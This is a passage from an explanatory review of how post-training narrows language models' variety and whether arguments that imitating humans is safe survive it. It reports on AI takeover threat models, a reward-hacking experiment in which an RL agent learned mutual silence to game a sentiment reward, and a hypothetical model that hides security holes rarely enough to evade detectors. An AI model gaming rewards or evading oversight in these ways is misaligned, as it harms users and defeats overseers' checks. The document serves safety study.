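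Some of that gap comes from having only ten responses. In the pet example, ten answers from a perfect imitator would still have an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.15 from the human probabilities. But *CogGym* also found that the model's repeated responses were much less diverse than people's, so small samples are unlikely to be the main cause. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) cites a similar result by Gu and colleagues, in which models were better at working out a probability distribution than at sampling from it.

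A program could therefore prompt a model for the distribution and use a random number generator to pick an answer from it. This would work for pets or survey options, but no model can list every possible essay with its probability. Stated probabilities also have errors. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites evidence that models' stated confidence in their answers is often too high and usually a multiple of five.

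The evidence that verbalized sampling recovers the right probabilities is narrower than the evidence that it adds variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states, its stated probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a public pretraining corpus (KL divergence 0.12). But how often a state appears in web text may differ from how often people would name it. A direct test would compare the stated probabilities with answers from people given the same request.

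### Why a convincing persona isn't enough

A prompt can make a model pass for a person in conversation. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,023 games played by psychology students and online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Every language model was instructed to convince the interrogator that it was human. Some were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

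| System | Chosen as the human, with persona | Chosen as the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |

ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its games, so interrogators could usually spot a weak imitation. Jones and Bergen also selected the persona through an earlier study, in which they tried five prompts and seven models and kept the combinations that did best.

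With the persona, GPT-4.5 was chosen as the human 73% of the time. If its conversations had matched people's, interrogators would have chosen it half the time. The conversations therefore differed, and someone who knew the result could reverse every verdict and be right 73% of the time. If we treat the two conversations in a game as independent, the AUROC bound puts the TV between GPT-4.5's conversations and human ones at 0.27 or more. Without the persona, interrogators identified the human 64% of the time, which gives a minimum of only 0.15.

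These are only lower bounds, so they don't show that the persona moved GPT-4.5 further from people, but the higher win rate doesn't show that it moved closer either. It shows that the model fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than the actual people did. Interrogators most often judged by linguistic style and conversational flow, which a casual, slangy persona can easily change. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did.

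A single persona also does little for variety. GPT-4.5 played the same introverted young person in every game, while the humans it competed against were many different people. A reader with ten transcripts from one source could notice the repetition, just as ten "dog" answers reveal the tuned model in the pet example. Using many personas would help, but when Murthy and colleagues tried this on their colour task, no model reached the human score.

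### Can training keep the variety?

Post-training doesn't have to narrow a model as much as current recipes do. Further training on web pages restored much of the score that detectors give for human-like text, reinforcement learning applied directly to the Olmo 3 base model kept most of its variety, and fine-tuning on human choices improved Centaur's predictions. But none of these results shows that the model was also a good general assistant.

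Some of the lost variety can also return without retraining. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) resets a block of a tuned model's layers to their pretrained values. In three model families, this produced more diverse answers to open-ended questions while keeping precision high. The advantage remained when all the models used verbalized sampling, so the two methods can work together.

Developers have a practical reason to preserve variety during reinforcement learning. If a model's sampled attempts are all variants of the same solution, they earn similar rewards and the model stops improving. *PRISM* (2026), a training method unrelated to the preference dataset of that name, aims to keep the attempts varied.

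Typicality bias would be harder to avoid, because it lies in the preference data. To test for it, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness and checked whether raters found the more typical one more helpful. They measured typicality as the log probability per token under a base model. The estimated weight of typicality in the reward was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

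With $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.57 would make one answer about 17 times as likely relative to another if it were half a nat per token more typical. The true effect could be smaller, because clear writing may be both more typical and more helpful, and matching answers for correctness doesn't remove that overlap.

A developer could offset such a bias by rewarding entropy separately. The KL penalty consists of two parts:

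$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, m_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(m) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim m}[\log m_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

The entropy term favours variety, and the cross-entropy term favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability. *String Seed of Thought* describes work by Slocum and colleagues that gives the two terms separate weights. If the entropy weight is $\tau$ and the cross-entropy weight is $\beta$, the optimum is proportional to $m_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\tau} e^{r/\tau}$. Raising $\tau$ flattens the reference model's probabilities, but it also makes the reward less effective at suppressing bad answers.

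### Preferring rare good answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes the preference pairs used for training. Its method, DivPO, samples a pool of responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then prefers the rarest response among those near the top score and rejects the most common among those near the bottom, whereas ordinary DPO would pair the best response with the worst. If all the responses are equally good, DivPO prefers a rare one to a common one.

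In one experiment, models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct each invented 10,000 people at full temperature, giving a first name, city of birth and occupation. Variety is the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three fields. The DivPO rows use word frequency to measure rarity. The online versions draw new training pairs from the model as it changes.

| Model | Variety | Valid outputs | Quality score |
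|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

DivPO greatly increased variety with almost no loss of quality. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% matches the gap in percentage points between the two online methods. Online DivPO gained 30 points over the original model.

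The model trained with ordinary DPO produced about 2,280 different first names, compared with about 1,390 from the original model. Its apparent drop in variety is misleading because the original model had fewer than half as many valid outputs, and a smaller set contains fewer repeats. Online DPO did reduce variety, to about 1,160 names.

The gains extended to longer text. Lanchantin and colleagues report that story diversity rose by 74.6% with similar win rates. On general instructions, diversity rose by 46.2%, and the win rate was 2.4% higher than with DPO.

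However, DivPO aims to make equally good answers about equally likely, while people favour some good answers over others. In the pet example, a model that gave each of the three answers a third of the time would be far more varied than the tuned model but only slightly closer to the human distribution, at a distance of 0.27 instead of 0.33.

### Reversing the KL penalty

Another option is to keep the reward and reverse the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that reversing the divergence doesn't help a flexible model if the target stays the same. But putting the reference model first in the penalty changes the target itself. The objective becomes

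$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim m}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(m_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, m), \qquad m^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, m_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where the constant $\lambda$ is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with low rewards now lose probability much more slowly than under the exponential formula. The table applies both penalties to the human pet probabilities, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

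| Penalty | $\beta$ | Dog | Cat | Rabbit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.0008% | 0.998 |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 93.7% | 5.3% | 0.9% | 0.964 |
| Usual | 0.25 | 93.4% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 0.966 |

At the same $\beta$, the reversed penalty keeps much more variety but yields somewhat less reward. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because their average rewards are nearly equal. Their entropies are also about equal, at 0.26. The reversed penalty keeps "rabbit" three times as common as in the other row, partly by making "cat" less common, so here it protects the rarest answer without adding variety overall.

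*Beyond Reverse KL* extends DPO to other divergences in this way. Dierking and colleagues also cite experiments by Go and colleagues, who found that the choice of divergence involves a trade-off between alignment and diversity. The best choice depends on how much reward a developer is willing to give up for more diversity.

### Training towards a chosen distribution

The ordinary SFT loss can preserve human variety if the training answers come from many different people. Sorensen and colleagues' *Spectrum Tuning* changes post-training so that models cover a wider distribution of answers and are easier to steer with prompts. Its task collection includes individual people's answers, and training on these is closer to the goal of matching a population than rewarding rare answers is.

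Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which lets a developer specify how often each perspective should appear. It adds a penalty to the RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim m}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, m_{\text{ref}}) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ gives the share of the model's answers that express each perspective, $q$ is the target and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the new penalty. At the optimum, $p$ is proportional to

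$$p_{\text{RLHF}}^{\,\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\; q^{\,\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

where $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ gives the shares that ordinary RLHF would produce. Within each perspective, the reward still determines which answers the model prefers.

If we treat the pets as perspectives, take the human answers as the target and set $\beta = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 1$, the tuned model's 93.4%, 6.3% and 0.3% become 71%, 24% and 5%. The total variation distance from the human answers drops from 0.33 to 0.11, but the average reward also drops, from 0.97 to 0.83. Matching people necessarily lowers the average reward when they often choose answers that the reward model scores lower, but not when the answers have equal rewards.

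In two preliminary runs, Dierking and colleagues rewarded a model for taking one side of a disagreement while setting a target distribution for a different disagreement. The divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. But training also narrowed the model where it had no target, as the rewarded side's average probability by default rose from 43% to 97% and from 82% to 91%, respectively.

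The developer chose these targets, but they could instead come from surveys of people. The method also matches the distribution across all relevant questions together, not for each question separately. A model could meet the target by always giving an individualist answer to one question and a collectivist answer to the next, so its ten answers to either question could still be the same.

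## Do arguments for the safety of imitating humans survive post-training?

Some AI safety researchers have argued that a system trained to imitate people would be about as safe as the people it imitates. They reason that if the system produces each output about as often as a person would, and people rarely do a given harmful thing, then the system will rarely do it either. If they are right, keeping a model close to the human distribution would limit serious harm as well as preserve variety.

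Cohen and Hutter apply this reasoning to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, whereas an advanced imitation learner should imitate people well.

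Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers objections. One is that "achieve this goal optimally" may be simpler to learn than "achieve this goal as a human would", and the optimal way might include seizing control. They reply that nobody in the training data behaved optimally in that sense, so a capable learner could tell the two apart. Another is that a learner might predict text as if it were continuing a story about a superintelligent AI. They reply that the story's human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of that author wouldn't contain a working plan.

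These replies depend on the system being trained to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter don't extend them to reinforcement learners, which choose actions to maximise reward whether or not a person would choose the same ones. An RLHF model has been trained both to imitate and to maximise reward, so their argument doesn't directly cover it.

### How close is close enough?

Suppose a model never gives any output $y$ more than $C$ times as often as people do, so that $m(y) \le C\,h(y)$. Adding this up over a set $B$ of harmful outputs gives

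$$m(B) = \sum_{y \in B} m(y) \le C \sum_{y \in B} h(y) = C\,h(B)$$

If people cause some harm in one case in a million and $C$ is 10, the model causes it in at most one case in 100,000.

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer to have a guarantee of this kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and might crash the market because its goal doesn't mention crashes. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as what human traders do, and picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of them. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of human strategies would therefore crash the market at most ten times as often as human traders do.

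Choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ humanlike samples has a similar guarantee, with $C = n$, because the system can only choose an output that is among the samples. Both guarantees weaken if the system makes a new choice at every step. Six choices in a row, each with $C = 10$, could make a sequence of actions a million times as likely as it is for people.

A small KL divergence is a much weaker guarantee, because it limits only the average log ratio and a rare output contributes little to an average. Write $a$ for $m(B)$ and $b$ for $h(B)$. The divergence splits exactly into

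$$\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,h) = a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} + a\,\mathrm{KL}_B + (1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rest}}$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_B$ compares the model with people among harmful outputs only, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rest}}$ does so among all the others. Neither can be negative, so the first two terms can't add up to more than the whole divergence. A model reaches this limit if it keeps the human proportions within each group and changes only how often it does harm.

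If people cause a harm once in a million cases, a model with a divergence of 1 nat over a whole output could cause it in about 9.5% of cases. At $a = 0.095$, the first term is $0.095 \times \ln 95{,}000$, or about 1.09, and the second is about −0.09, so they sum to about 1 nat.

| $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,h)$ over a whole output | Highest rate if people do it once in a million | Highest rate if people do it once in a trillion |
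|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 39% |

At 1 nat, making the harm a million times rarer among people only about halves the limit on how often the model could do it. Over a 500-token text, 1 nat is only 0.002 nats per token. At 13.8 nats, a model could always do something that people do one time in a million.

Two systems at the same KL divergence from a base distribution can have very different guarantees. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of its base distribution has a divergence of at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, and it takes an action that has a one-in-a-million chance under that distribution at most 0.001% of the time. If we know only that a model's divergence is 2.3 nats, it could take such an action up to 20% of the time.

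Other measures of distance from human text allow even more harm. With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.01, a model could do harm in 1% of cases, no matter how rarely people do. Pretraining minimises the KL divergence with the human distribution as the first argument. If that divergence is 1 nat, the model could spend 63% of its probability on things that people never do.

### An imitator that asks for help

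A system that learns to imitate a person from examples can't know exactly how likely the person is to take each action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, deal with this by making the imitator cautious. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

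In the paper's toy example, a travel agency employee picks restaurant features for fussy clients, who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. At one point, plausible models gave one combination of features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

If the true model of the person stays in the plausible set, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action without asking for help than the person would be to choose that action. This is a pointwise bound with $C = 1$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events that would be very unlikely if the person were in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge, and that the imitator asks for help less often over time.

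The numerical guarantees are extremely loose. The limit on the sum of the cubed request probabilities is about $2 \times 10^{50}$ with the toy example's settings and equal starting weights for all the candidate models, although a sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The proofs also assume that one of the candidate models is exactly right, which the researchers concede is often unrealistic. An ordinary language model lacks the safeguard. When it is unsure what a person would write, it spreads its probability over many tokens and the sampler picks one.

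### Predicting people and reasoning like people

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained model as a predictor of what its developers' data collection would record, much as a model might predict what a camera will show. A user conditions the predictor with a prompt. If the prompt looks like the start of a careful researcher's report, the model predicts the rest.

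This version of the argument depends on the model continuing to predict text, and on it predicting the right people. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model might predict another AI's output without its users knowing. They wouldn't trust even a human who was trying their best to mimic a malign superintelligence. This problem is likely to grow even without post-training, because so much new web text is machine-written.

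Hubinger and colleagues count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another way to condition a model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* shows mathematically that the ideal result is the starting model updated on evidence, with the reward determining how strongly the evidence favours each output. Conditioning on evidence that has probability $s$ under the starting model can't multiply any output's probability by more than $1/s$. This view restores a pointwise bound, but the bound is weak if very few of the starting model's outputs score highly. Hubinger and colleagues are also unsure that prediction is the best way to understand RLHF models, and a real training run may end far from the ideal result.

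*Cognitive Emulation*, a 2023 research proposal from Conjecture, sets a stricter condition. The company wants systems that are "as safe as humans, for the same reasons", built from parts whose reasoning people can follow. Replacing the people in an organisation with such systems should not drastically change how the organisation behaves.

Conjecture's proposal requires more than humanlike output, so even a base model that matched human text perfectly would not qualify. Conjecture also explicitly rejects the standard recipe of pretraining a large model and then applying fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The proposal therefore doesn't cover models made this way, and evidence that post-training moves them away from human text doesn't count against it.

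### Why staying close to an imitator isn't enough

The RLHF penalty measures the tuned model's distance from the starting model, not from people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the tuned model can be very far from people even if the starting model is close to both.

Suppose people never do a certain thing, and a base model wrongly gives it a probability of 0.5%. The mistake adds only 0.005 nats to the pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning that stays within 1 nat of the base model could raise the probability to 30%, and the tuned model's divergence from people would be infinite.

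Cohen and colleagues argue that a good imitator has to make mistakes like this in unfamiliar situations, because it can't rule out behaviour it couldn't have observed. Their proof uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. One explanation of human behaviour is a program that acts like a person until some new event happens, then does whatever earns a near-maximal reward. If adding this switch makes the program $\Delta$ bits longer than one that only acts like a person, the longer program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the shorter one. Both make the same predictions until the event happens, so earlier data can't change the ratio of their weights.

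A tuned model can adopt the reward-seeking behaviour by adding about $\Delta \ln 2$ nats of KL divergence in total, however long the behaviour lasts. The code for finding a high-reward plan would probably take hundreds of bits, so the total might be about 200 nats. That is a lot for one chat reply, but only 0.002 nats per token over an agent's lifetime of 100,000 tokens.

More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep turning up. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars still meet new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

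Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the base model Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an agent built on Mixtral learned to write the teacher's. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens.

The agent learned to say nothing. When the student also said nothing, the classifier rated the empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. With a 20-nat budget, the agent used much of it early to establish mutual silence, which then continued using almost no more of it. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

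An agent that always does one rare thing can stay within 10 nats of the base model only if the base model does it at least once in about 22,000 conversations ($e^{10}$). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably more than 10 nats from people. But they didn't check this against human conversations, and web transcripts may contain blank turns because of formatting errors.

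The experiment used one base model and one reward, and the resulting behaviour, silence, is hardly dangerous. It also didn't test the proof's assumption that behaviour with near-maximal reward is usually simple. But it shows that a modest total divergence budget can allow a lasting change in behaviour. With longer conversations and the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower.

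Limiting TV instead would be worse, even with a perfect imitation of a trusted person as the starting point. Moving a given amount of probability increases TV equally whichever action receives it, so the agent maximizes expected reward by moving as much as the limit allows to the actions with the highest expected reward. If those actions are harmful, a TV limit of 0.05 lets the agent take them an extra 5% of the time.

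Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from 2021 as the starting model. It never gives an action more probability than the person it imitates does, so an agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Even with one, a budget of 1 nat would let an agent take a one-in-a-million action 9.5% of the time, and would completely rule out only actions the person would never take. Some training, such as Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, has no KL penalty.

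### Lost variety and amplified behaviour

Losing variety doesn't by itself break a pointwise bound. If 60% of people answer "dog" and a model always does, the model gives that answer 1.67 times as often as people do, so the bound holds with $C = 1.67$. The model never gives any of the other answers, including any harmful ones. A model can therefore be very easy to recognise from ten answers without ever doing anything unusual for a person.

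However, the bound is useless for exact wording. A person has almost no chance of writing one particular 500-word essay, so a model that often repeats an essay exceeds the human rate by an enormous factor without doing any harm. The relevant ratios compare how often an agent and a person doing the same job take a given kind of action, such as deleting files without permission.

Amplified habits are more worrying than missing ones. GPT-4o uses "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, which is harmless but suggests that post-training can make a rare habit much more common, apparently without anyone intending it. If a harmful habit that occurred once in a million cases increased by the same factor, it would occur about once in 6,500.

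Based on the reward formula for RLHF, such habits may be found among outputs that people rarely produce but that get high reward because of a flaw in the reward. If a model does something people never do, the bound fails for every $C$. Post-training can also amplify uncommon choices, since it changed which choices models ranked first in psychology experiments.

Narrowing can still weaken safety when safety depends on independent judgments. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a dangerous flaw in 1% of plans. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in one plan in 10,000. If the reviewers are instead copies of a model that always makes the same mistakes, both miss it in one plan in 100, which is 100 times as often, even though each copy is as reliable as a human reviewer.

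Text detectors don't measure rare events or actions. Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors respond to traces of instruction tuning and to local context. A detector could identify a harmless chatbot every time by its distinctive style. Another model might write exactly as people do except in one answer in 10,000, where it hides a security hole in a program. Its total variation distance from human text would be at most 0.0001, so no detector could reach an AUROC above 0.5001.

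The samples in detector studies are also far too small to reveal rare harm. If 500 texts contain nothing harmful, a researcher can rule out only rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million harmless texts. Tests of how well models predict human choices come closer to measuring actions, but their average scores also hide rare events.

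### Does it matter if tuning changes only a few tokens?

One reply to these concerns is that post-training barely changes a model. Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model write an answer by always choosing its most likely token. They then checked how highly the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. They called a position unshifted if the base model also ranked the token first, marginal if it ranked the token second or third, and shifted if it ranked the token lower.

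*Nudging* (2024) summarises earlier work as finding that post-training caused a large shift at only a small number of positions. Its own similar analysis of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo found that the base and post-trained versions of a model disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain. *The Imitation Game* (2026) used the same categories on reasoning and maths problems, and found much smaller shifts after GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, than after SFT. Much of the shift from SFT concerned what to say and how to present it.

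A few tokens can still determine the rest of an answer. *Nudging* is a method for making a base model behave like a tuned one by inserting some of the tuned model's tokens as it writes. An answer to a dangerous request will go very differently after "Sure" than after "Sorry", even if the base model would have predicted every later token. Lin and colleagues' test gives the base model the tuned model's text so far, so it doesn't show whether the base model would have begun the answer the same way.

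A few changed tokens can also add up to a large divergence. Suppose tuning changes 10 tokens in a 200-token answer, raising each from a probability of 10% to nearly 100%. Those tokens alone contribute about 23 nats, well above the 13.8 nats needed to make a one-in-a-million event certain. Comparing tokens by rank misses other changes, because a token that goes from 40% to 99% counts as unshifted if it was already the most likely.

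### Are people a safe standard?

The second premise, that people rarely do the harmful thing, depends on which people a model imitates. A base model learns from fraudsters and bullies as well as careful experts, and if a prompt resembles a fraudster's messages, the model is likely to continue in the same vein. Even an act that occurs in only one in a million conversations would happen about once a day in a service that handles a million conversations a day.

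For quantilizers, *When to use quantilization* explicitly assumes that teachers may leave some failures out of the reward, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. Conjecture bases its case on long experience of how human minds behave in ordinary conditions, and of the laws and institutions that keep people in check, rather than claiming that people are inherently safe. A reader of the proposal objected that society hasn't learned to control even corporations, whose leaders race to build AI despite the risks.

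Tuned models may behave better than the average person. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and Binz and colleagues cite studies in which newer models with more post-training gave more rational answers where earlier models had shown humanlike biases. A tuned model that helps with fraud less often than people do is safer in that respect because it has moved away from human behaviour.

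Once post-training has moved a model away from human text, the case for its safety depends on tests of its behavior and on the training signal, rather than on imitation. That signal can be wrong; for example, LMArena users tended to vote against responses that refused harmful requests.

Training also deals best with harms that developers have thought of, whereas the imitation argument is meant to cover harms that nobody has listed. According to a comment under *Explained Simply*, a LessWrong summary of quantilizers, Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best approach when designers know a safe way to act but know nothing about how much harm other actions do, except that the amount isn't negative. Developers usually know more than that about some harms and nothing about others. They could train against the harms they know and separately limit how much more often a model takes any other kind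 of action than people do. To check such a limit, they would need records of people doing the same tasks with the same tools.
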